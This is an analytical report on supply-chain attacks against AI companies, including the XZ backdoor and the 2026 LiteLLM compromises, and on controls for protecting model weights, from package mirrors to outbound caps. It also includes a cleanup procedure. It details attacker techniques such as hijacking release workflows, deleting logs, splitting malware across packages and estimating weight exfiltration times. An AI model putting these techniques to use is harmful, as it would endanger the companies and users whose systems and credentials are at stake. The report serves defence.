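None of the victims named so far has reported that planted code reached a cluster training a frontier model or that anyone stole model weights through a malicious dependency, though three cases come close.

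Planted code in the malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning has very probably run inside somebody's training jobs, but no victim has described what it found on a large cluster.

Attackers have also broken into AI clusters through Ray, a framework that many AI companies use to spread work over several machines. RAND reports that the attackers compromised models, reached sensitive data and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. They exploited flaws in Ray itself rather than code planted in it, but the case shows how exposed such clusters can be once an attacker finds any way to run code on them.

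In the third case, the breach at Fireworks, attackers did access some customers' weights. Fireworks was still investigating when it disclosed this, so the breach is weak evidence either way about dependencies.

The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a company might not announce the theft of its weights. Most of the malware in these attacks was written to find passwords, and an attacker who wanted weights would write different code and try much harder to stay hidden.

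### Six controls and what they cost researchers

**Short-lived credentials** expire after minutes or hours, so a stolen key soon stops working. They protect less against malware that is still running, which can use the key immediately, as the TanStack attacker did. The main difficulty is with long jobs. A six-week training run has to renew its access to storage repeatedly, and it may stop if the renewal service fails. The company also has to find its old permanent keys. According to a count cited by RAND, 5.5 of every 1,000 GitHub commits contain an exposed secret. At that rate, a repository with 10,000 commits would have about 55 such commits, and deleting a key from the latest version leaves it in the history.

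**Builds without secrets.** Most build steps only compile or test code, so a company can run them on machines that hold no credentials and wipe those machines afterwards. A short final job, which installs no outside packages, then gets the publishing credential. LiteLLM's build lacked this separation when it ran the malicious Trivy scanner. Builds get slower because each stage starts on a clean machine and the stages can't share a cache that untrusted code could modify. Researchers will mostly notice the change when a test needs a private dataset or a paid model service, since somebody has to set up restricted access for that test.

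**AI companies can block training jobs from the open internet.** These jobs usually need to reach only their data, their storage and the other machines in the job. The malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning and Mistral's Python package both downloaded their main program after they started, so they would have failed on a machine without internet access. The block also has to cover DNS lookups, because the fake torchtriton package sent files out through them. To test the block, RAND suggests placing software inside the protected area to repeatedly try to contact an outside server.

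This is inconvenient for researchers, who can't install a missing package halfway through a job, download a new dataset from Hugging Face or send progress charts to an online service unless the company provides internal versions. A company can reduce the inconvenience by keeping a more open cluster for early experiments and a closed one for valuable models. The separation works only if credentials from the open cluster don't give access to the closed one.

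**An approved package mirror** supplies only package versions that somebody has accepted, whereas an ordinary internal server may copy anything from PyPI on request. If a training stack has 300 packages with ten releases each a year, and each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing every release would take 1,000 hours, or more than half of one engineer's year. Updating every package once a quarter would cut that to 400 hours. The delay annoys researchers most when they want to try a library that came out this week. They could try it on the open cluster, while the closed cluster gets packages only from the mirror.

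**Separate signing machines.** OpenAI's Mac workflow installed outside packages in a job that also handled the signing certificate. A separate machine can receive the finished app, check its hash, sign it and send it back, without installing anything or contacting the internet. The certificate then never has to be stored in a code repository. Researchers barely notice this control when it covers only the company's apps. It disrupts their work much more if the training cluster accepts only signed code, because they may change an experiment several times a day. Signing also doesn't detect changes an attacker made to the app earlier in the build.

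**Limits on outbound data** can slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. In one RAND example, a server sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. Suppose a model takes up 1 terabyte at 16 bits per weight. A thief could shrink it to 250 gigabytes by keeping four bits of each weight, and RAND warns that as little as a quarter of some models might be dangerous. A quarter of the shrunken model is 62.5 gigabytes, which would take nearly 18 years to send at that rate.

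RAND also suggests a looser limit, a hardware-enforced cap of 5% of the weights' size per year, but this gives much less protection. For the same model, the cap would be 50 gigabytes a year, and the thief would need only 15 months. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the full file.

Such limits don't protect small secrets. At 400 kilobytes an hour, an attacker could get a stolen key out almost at once. The 5 gigabytes that TeamPCP advertised would take about 17 months, though the attacker could send the most useful files first. The limit also makes ordinary work harder. According to RAND, many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access to the weights, so researchers would have to use them inside the protected area.

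Monitoring traffic would be less disruptive than capping it, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that the methods used to monitor ordinary company networks may not cope with the volume of data in AI training. It adds that decisions about containing an attack are harder when every hour of stopped computing is expensive.

### What published guidance asks about dependencies

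RAND's 2024 report sets out five security levels for protecting model weights, from SL1, designed to stop amateur attackers, to SL5, designed to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What it asks about outside software | What it asks about isolation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Check the reputation of important software before adopting it | Control and log access to the weights |
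| SL2 | Review the security of vendors and suppliers | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | List all installed software, and hold suppliers whose code could reach sensitive material to the company's own standard | Allow access to weights only through restricted interfaces |
| SL4 | Run only approved programs, require SLSA Level 3 and check the whole dependency tree | Limit all outbound connections in hardware |
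| SL5 | Build software internally or take it from an exceptionally reliable source | Use a completely isolated network or special tamperproof hardware |

The first two levels would have done little against the attacks of 2024 and 2026. XZ Utils, Axios and LiteLLM all had good reputations, and unpaid maintainers don't fill in security questionnaires as vendors do. Taken literally, SL3's rule on suppliers would apply to the maintainers of every small package that a training job imports, few of whom could match the security of an AI company. In practice, the company would have to do that work itself, for example by reviewing and building the packages.

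SL4 would have excluded both the XZ archives, which Jia Tan built personally, and TanStack's packages, whose attestations reached only Level 2. It would probably also exclude much of the normal training stack. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies, and says securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort.

At SL3, personal devices must also install critical security updates within two days. This is compatible with a waiting period that exempts security fixes.

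The 2024 report covers theft of weights but not sabotage of a model's behaviour. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for the highest security level, covers both. The weights would sit in "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections. Only code that had passed testing and been signed could run there, and the enclaves would contain as little software as possible.

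Such an enclave would have stopped the password-stealing malware of 2026 from sending anything to its operators. It would be less reliable against a backdoor like the one in XZ, because testers could miss it and sign the package. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that an attacker may get data out by combining several individually permitted operations. One expert told RAND that isolated classified networks have about 300 unintended communications with the internet a year, so planted code might eventually get a chance to send something out.

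The draft would make some research much harder. Each enclave must stay in one building, and transfers above its outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may rule out training one model across several data centres. As a speculative alternative, they suggest that sites could exchange updates once a day on disks carried between them.

The task force behind the draft isn't asking companies to accept such rules yet. Many security engineers would doubt that any company will do so while its competitors don't. For now, the task force wants companies to make the slow preparations, such as suitable buildings and hardware, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights also treats the upper levels as optional and costly. It places supply-chain checks at its third level, which RAND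 thinks companies can begin to reach today. RAND expects the fourth and fifth levels to change how researchers work, travel and talk to each other.

There are no established standards for AI data centres yet, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST. Guo and Tomlinson cite the torchtriton attack as an example of the threat to these data centres. They suggest rate limits on traffic into and out of high-security sites, but leave the wider supply chain to separate work.

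There is little public information about how far companies have got. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. That was one person's guess, and it is now a year and a half old. Staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft but, according to the draft, don't necessarily endorse all of it.

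In its statements, OpenAI describes a minimum release age for dependencies, provenance checks and better protection for credentials in its build system. All three apply to the laptops and build machines where its incidents began. They are much less demanding than SL4's review of every dependency, and OpenAI has not said when every device will have them. Mistral's advisory tells customers how to clean their machines but doesn't describe any changes to Mistral's own.

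## Judging how long a foothold lasts, and removing it

When a package index deletes a malicious release, the attacker may keep much of what they gained. Copies of the release can survive in caches and container images, and the credentials it stole work until somebody revokes them. An attacker who has become a maintainer can publish again. The table gives an example of how long each of these has lasted.

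| What lasts | Example | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The malicious release | LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes | The index removes it |
| Copies of the release | The XZ backdoor in Debian's images on Docker Hub | At least 17 months | Somebody finds and deletes each copy |
| An exposed credential | A LiteLLM master key, May to October 2026 | 136 days before the attacker used it | Its owner revokes it, or it expires |
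| A maintainer's position | Jia Tan at XZ Utils | 15 months from the first direct commit | The project removes the person |

### The XZ backdoor in Docker images

Projects publish container images on registries such as Docker Hub, and other people build their own images on top of them. An image does not change after it is built, so one that included the backdoored XZ library in March 2024 still includes it, regardless of later changes to Debian's packages.

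The security company Binarly came across some of these images while testing a tool on about 15 terabytes of images it had collected for another purpose. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (August 2025) lists 12 Debian images on Docker Hub that still contained the backdoor. Binarly then looked for images that other people had built on those 12. Docker Hub doesn't list the images that use a given base, so the researchers assembled a list of likely repositories by hand and with Google searches. They found 24 more infected images.

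For four of the 24, the infected version was the newest one available. One of these was for build machines that run Jenkins, a common build system, and two contained OpenCV, a computer-vision library. The true number of infected images is probably much higher, because Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories and Binarly checked only Debian-based images, going only one level up from the original 12.

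Binarly asked Debian to take the images down in a request titled *Docker Hub Debian image contains CVE-2024-3094 backdoor* (Haruyama, 2025). The request first went to Debian's cloud team, which closed it 13 minutes later because another group maintained the images. That group decided to leave them up. According to The Hacker News (2025), the maintainers called the images a "historical curiosity" and thought exploitation extremely unlikely. It's FOSS's *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub* quotes one of them, Tianon Gravi, as saying that the images were very old and came from development versions of Debian, which nobody should have used in production. Arch Linux, by contrast, removed its affected installation, virtual-machine and container images from its mirrors in 2024, according to its notice *The xz package has been backdoored*.

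Debian was right that the XZ backdoor poses little danger in a container, since it works only through an SSH server and most containers don't run one. The same argument wouldn't apply to an old image containing one of the malicious LiteLLM releases, because that malware would run as soon as somebody started Python in it.

### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026 began with a credential that the team knew it had exposed. According to the project's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), somebody committed a configuration file to a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal copy of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI coding agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.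 Overwriting a commit hides a key from new visitors but doesn't remove copies people have already made.

On 10 October an attacker used the key to get into the platform. The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes, and the one they used belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. Nobody had restricted what the token could do. GitHub treats tokens of this type as having passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker never had to confirm a sensitive change with a second device.

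That evening the attacker added workflows to temporary branches of two repositories. The workflows sent out any secrets they could read, including tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker deleted the records of both runs within minutes. The attacker also got into other internal systems, mostly looking for keys to paid AI models.

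LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after the March attack. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), an analysis on a Korean PyTorch forum, lists a separate release repository, trusted publishing and signed container images among the changes. On 21 October the attacker tried to get a change to the release repository approved in the normal way, but failed. They then used the owner's token to switch off the protection and pointed the release process at their own repository, "Berri-AI/litellm" (the real one is "BerriAI/litellm").

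A release normally needed an engineer to start it and a special account, locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, letting any engineer approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang points out that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, but doing so would have left a more conspicuous log entry.

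LiteLLM's official system then built, signed and published the attacker's code. The main events on 21 October were as follows.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker switches off protections and redirects the release process |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Infected container images appear on two registries |
| 11:53 | The attacker deletes the records of the release |
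| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | The last infected images leave Docker Hub |

The Docker images stayed up longest because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. It was early morning in California.

In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found three added files that had never been in LiteLLM's public source. Two of them ran whenever any Python program started. The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and tokens for AI tools. If it could reach a LiteLLM server's database, it also took every AI provider key stored there. On Linux and macOS, a background process repeated the theft every hour, and downloaded and ran any new code the attacker supplied. A company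 that replaced its keys while this process was running could have lost the new ones too.

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. PyTorchKR warns that mirrors and build caches account for some of these, so the number of infected machines could be much lower. At LiteLLM's usual rate in late 2026, people would have downloaded the package about 270,000 times in that window, so very roughly one download in five or six was the malicious version. The rest were presumably older versions that users had pinned or cached.

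About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was trying victims' stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models each account could use, according to Martin. Wiz said this matched "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on somebody else's account and leave the owner with the bill. When Martin reported this on 26 October, no victim had publicly confirmed a breach.

Other stolen credentials may go unsold for much longer. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported in August 2026 that data from the March LiteLLM attack had appeared online, five months after the theft. The stolen keys still worked unless their owners had revoked them. SSH keys normally have no expiry date, so even those that the fake torchtriton package stole in 2022 would still give access to any server whose owner never removed them.

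### Why an attacker might start years early

An attacker would go after a future model's software years before training begins mainly because trust takes time to earn. Jia Tan took 28 months to get from a first patch to a backdoor. At that pace, an attacker who wanted a backdoor in place for a model that finishes training in spring 2029 would have to start by the end of 2026.

Some packages also stay in use long enough to make this worthwhile. PyTorch's nightly builds needed the Triton compiler in December 2022, and the PyTorch release of October 2026 still does. A company that trained a new model every year during that time could have replaced its GPUs and rewritten its training script while continuing to install Triton. Upgrading Triton would have removed code planted in an old release, but anyone with the right to publish the package could have added the code again.

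In *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, published in late July 2026 and revised in August, AWS describes attackers it has seen trying to gain trust in advance. Some publish a useful package and maintain it for weeks or months before using it to do harm. Others try to become contributors to an existing project.

AWS also describes two ways to keep planted code hidden while the attacker waits. A package can contain nothing harmful but fetch a script or settings from a server the attacker controls. When the attacker changes what the server sends, every installed copy can become malicious at the same time, without a new release to scan. The attacker can also split the malicious code among several packages. One might hold an encrypted file that looks like settings, another the code to decrypt it, and a third, published later, the code that runs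 it. A scanner that examines one package at a time would find nothing wrong.

These methods would suit an attacker waiting for a particular model, but there is little evidence that anyone uses them this way. AWS doesn't name the packages or give numbers, and a few months is much shorter than Jia Tan's wait of more than two years.

### Why planted code may not last until it is useful

An attacker who starts early has to guess what the training stack will look like years later. The company may switch frameworks, write its own replacement for a small package, or keep a private copy that it rarely updates. Even if the guess is right, another developer's routine work can break the attack, as nearly happened to the XZ backdoor when systemd changed how it loads liblzma.

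Suppose the foothold has a probability *q* of ending in each quarter, for example through an edit, a change of package or discovery. The chance that it survives *n* quarters is then (1 − *q*)^*n*. The values below are assumptions, since nobody has measured *q*.

| Chance of loss each quarter | Survives one year | Survives three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 54% |
| 10% | 66% | 28% |
| 20% | 41% | 7% |

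A well-funded attacker could improve these odds by working on several packages at once. With five independent footholds, each with a 28% chance of lasting three years, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.72^5, or about 81%. But the footholds might not be independent, because investigators who find one can use evidence from it to find others.

While investigating the Axios attack, Amazon found a web domain from 2025 that led to typo-crypto, an obscure npm package where the same attackers had hidden malware in March 2025. Amazon also connects them to attacks on two very popular packages, debug and chalk, in September 2025. It attributes all these attacks to a North Korean group with medium confidence, based on reused code, similar methods and the servers the malware contacted.

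The typo-crypto malware ran only when a program gave it an input beginning with certain digits, and it apparently went unreported for about a year. But hardly anyone downloaded the package, and AWS thinks the group was using it to practise. Malware in a package that few people install or examine is much more likely to go unnoticed than malware in torch.

AWS thinks the group wants money, and the group's larger attacks fit that explanation. Wiz found that the attack on the debug and chalk packages affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Attackers who want money have little reason to wait years for one victim if they can reach that many so quickly.

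The October attacker at LiteLLM made a similar choice. They controlled every one of the project's repositories for 11 days and could have tried to stay longer, but they published a malicious release, and an outside researcher reported it within half an hour. They had spent much of their time inside LiteLLM looking for AI model keys, which they could use or sell immediately.

Even an attacker who wants model weights might do better to wait. The group that deceived the Axios maintainer needed only about two weeks. A government could postpone an operation like that until a valuable model was nearly finished, when it would know which company had the model and what software the company used. But such access tends to end within hours, and copying a model of a terabyte or more from a company that limits outbound traffic could take much longer.

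AWS links XZ to the attacks on debug, chalk and Axios because in each case the attackers used a maintainer's reputation once, when it would give them the most access. An important difference is that Jia Tan spent more than two years earning that reputation, while the Axios attackers stole someone else's.

An attacker therefore has much more reason to start early on gaining a maintainer's position than on planting code. A position survives updates, and there is nothing malicious to find while its holder does honest work, whereas planted code can be discovered or broken from the day it goes in. The XZ attacker seems to have understood this, since they planted the code only at the end of their long preparation. A company that wants to stop such an attacker has to check who can publish its important packages, because scanning the packages may find nothing until the attack begins.

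### Whether the lack of other cases is reassuring

XZ Utils is the only publicly confirmed case of an attacker spending years becoming a maintainer of a core system library and then adding a backdoor. Such campaigns may be rare, or they may usually stay hidden. Which is more likely depends on how often outsiders discover such campaigns.

Suppose there have been either one or ten campaigns, and outsiders are equally likely to discover each one. The table shows the probability that the public would know of exactly one.

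| Chance of discovering each campaign | If there was one | If there were ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 39% |

If outsiders discover half of all campaigns, one known case is strong evidence that there was only one, because ten campaigns would almost certainly have led to more discoveries. If they discover only a tenth, one known case fits ten campaigns about four times as well as it fits one. Without knowing the discovery rate, nobody can say whether the lack of other known cases points to few campaigns or to many undiscovered ones.

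There are only hints about the true rate. Freund found the XZ backdoor because of its author's mistakes. The typo-crypto malware lasted about a year. Binarly found infected images on Docker Hub well over a year after it released a free tool for detecting the XZ backdoor, so people can overlook even well-known planted code.

If a search would probably have found an attacker, finding nothing is better evidence that there isn't one than a mere lack of reports. Nealon's queries, described earlier, found no other attacker like Jia Tan, which is slightly reassuring about the projects they covered. But a more careful attacker could avoid the behaviour the queries detect, for example by letting somebody else merge their changes.

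A lack of reported attacks is weakest as evidence about attackers who have not acted yet. A maintainer who plans to plant code in 2028 is doing honest work today, and no scan of today's releases could detect the plan. Companies can reasonably conclude that successful attacks like XZ are not so common that people regularly find them by accident, but not that their own dependencies are free of such attacks.

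### How to remove planted code

The most urgent job is to stop the malware from running, because it could otherwise steal any new credentials stored on the machine. The rest of the procedure has four parts.

1. **Find every affected copy.** The company searches its lock files, container images, package caches and internal package server for the malicious version. It should identify images by their digest (a hash of the contents), because tags can mislead. After the October attack, LiteLLM removed some Docker tags and pointed others at clean images. A machine that had downloaded "latest" at noon could still hold the malware, although the same tag looked harmless by evening. The search also has to include images that the company's own teams built on top of an infected one.

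2. **Revoke every credential that the machine could read.** This includes files, environment variables, saved browser sessions and any cloud role that the machine can use without a password. Creating a new key doesn't always cancel the old one, so somebody has to try the old key and confirm that it fails. The company must also look for credentials that the attacker obtained with the first ones. At LiteLLM, revoking the owner's token after 10 October would have left the two engineers' tokens working.

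3. **Rebuild from known-clean inputs.** The company wipes the machine, then reinstalls it from a base image, lock file and packages that predate the attack. It shouldn't count on downloading them that day. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that in March PyPI quarantined the whole LiteLLM package, so nobody could download even a clean version. Companies therefore need their own copies of the releases they use.

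4. **Check what left the machine.** Someone has to list every package, image and code change that the machine or its credentials published after the infection, including anything that the attacker uploaded from elsewhere with a stolen token. The records held by the package index or container registry are better evidence than the build system's own logs, which the attacker may have deleted.

In the October case, removing the bad package with pip would have started the malware again, because pip is itself a Python program. PyTorchKR tells users to delete the planted files before reinstalling version 1.106.2. Wiping the machine is safer, since the background process could have downloaded other malware.

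Going back to an old version can also bring back an old flaw. When the October attack happened, LiteLLM was already sending paying customers a release that fixed a vulnerability it planned to disclose on 27 October. Users who returned to the clean public version had to watch for that disclosure and would probably have to update again within a week.

LiteLLM locked its public registries, then removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was sure the attacker hadn't touched. It also began to revoke every token for every internal system and outside service, whether or not it had evidence of theft. Two days without normal work was a serious disruption, but the company had just seen how much damage one forgotten key could do. By 23 October, it expected to be able to publish a safe release that day.

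If the attacker turns out to be a maintainer, the project has to remove their rights and review everything they contributed, as Collin did at XZ. Other projects that accepted the attacker's patches need to review those too. A company that uses the software can't do this on the projects' behalf, so it has to choose a version it trusts and wait for the review.

### One infected build machine

Suppose a company's build machine installs LiteLLM without a fixed version at 12:10 UTC on 21 October 2026. At 12:30 it finishes a container image for training jobs, with the malware inside, and uploads the image to the company's private registry. The machine holds a GitHub token, a publishing token for the company's internal package server, and a cloud key that can read the training data. An engineer sees a warning about LiteLLM at 15:00. The response might go like this.

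| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | Disconnect the machine, stop new builds and copy the disk for investigators | The hourly theft stops on this machine |
| 15:10 | Revoke the cloud key and both tokens from a clean computer | The attacker can't use them again |
| 15:40 | Search lock files, images and caches | The training image and a cached copy of LiteLLM 1.107.0 turn up |
| 16:00 | Delete the cached copy, block the image and stop the four training jobs that use it | No other machine can install either |
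| 16:20 | Revoke the storage keys that those jobs held | The attacker loses a second set of credentials |
| 17:00 | List everything that the machine's tokens published after 12:10 | An internal package has a release from 13:20 that no engineer recognises |
| 17:15 | Withdraw that release and find every machine that installed it | Two laptops need the same treatment |
| Next day | Wipe the machines and rebuild them from inputs dated before 21 October | Training can resume |

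The company revokes the cloud key first because an attacker is likely to try it soonest. In the real attack, the attacker was testing Amazon credentials by about 16:10, so the engineer who saw the warning at 15:00 had roughly an hour to revoke the key. The company would have been too late if it had finished its search before revoking anything.

PyPI's quarantine doesn't affect the cached copy of LiteLLM. If the company's package server had kept the file, it could have gone on infecting machines for months.

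The unexplained release at 13:20 raises the number of infected machines from one to three. The company has to repeat the whole procedure for each laptop, starting with its credentials, until it completes a round without finding anything new. Responders who stop after cleaning the first machine can easily miss the other two.

The four training jobs are harder to judge because each was saving copies of a model while malware ran beside it. Nothing in the published analyses suggests that the LiteLLM malware altered models, but it could download new code that nobody has analysed. The company can restart each job from the last checkpoint saved before the infected image arrived. This would take a few hours of computing, but much less work than investigating whether somebody changed the weights.

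### What the procedure cannot rule out

None of this recovers stolen data. The attacker had the cloud key for up to three hours and could have copied some of the training data. Storage logs may show large downloads, but only if the company had switched on detailed logging beforehand.

The attacker may also have reached a machine that the company never thinks to check. During those three hours, they could have used the GitHub token to add a new key or a workflow somewhere else, then removed the records. The LiteLLM attacker deleted workflow records on 10 and 21 October. Companies can make records harder to delete by sending logs to a separate system as they are written and keeping that system's credentials off the build machine.

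The larger uncertainty is whether "known-clean" inputs are actually clean. Inputs dated before 21 October don't contain this malware, but they may contain something else that nobody has found. Debian took this risk when it reverted to an XZ version from the period when Jia Tan managed releases. If Jia Tan had planted malicious code in that version too, even a careful rebuild from it would have restored that code.

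A company can reduce this risk by comparing the rebuilt packages with their public source and by using packages that someone outside the project has examined. Neither measure would reliably detect a flaw that a trusted maintainer had disguised as an ordinary bug. For the few machines that hold valuable weights, a company has good reason to replace credentials and rebuild on a regular schedule, without waiting for news of an attack. An attacker who can still alter one of the dependencies could return with the next update, but would have to do something new to get in, which gives the company another chance to notice.
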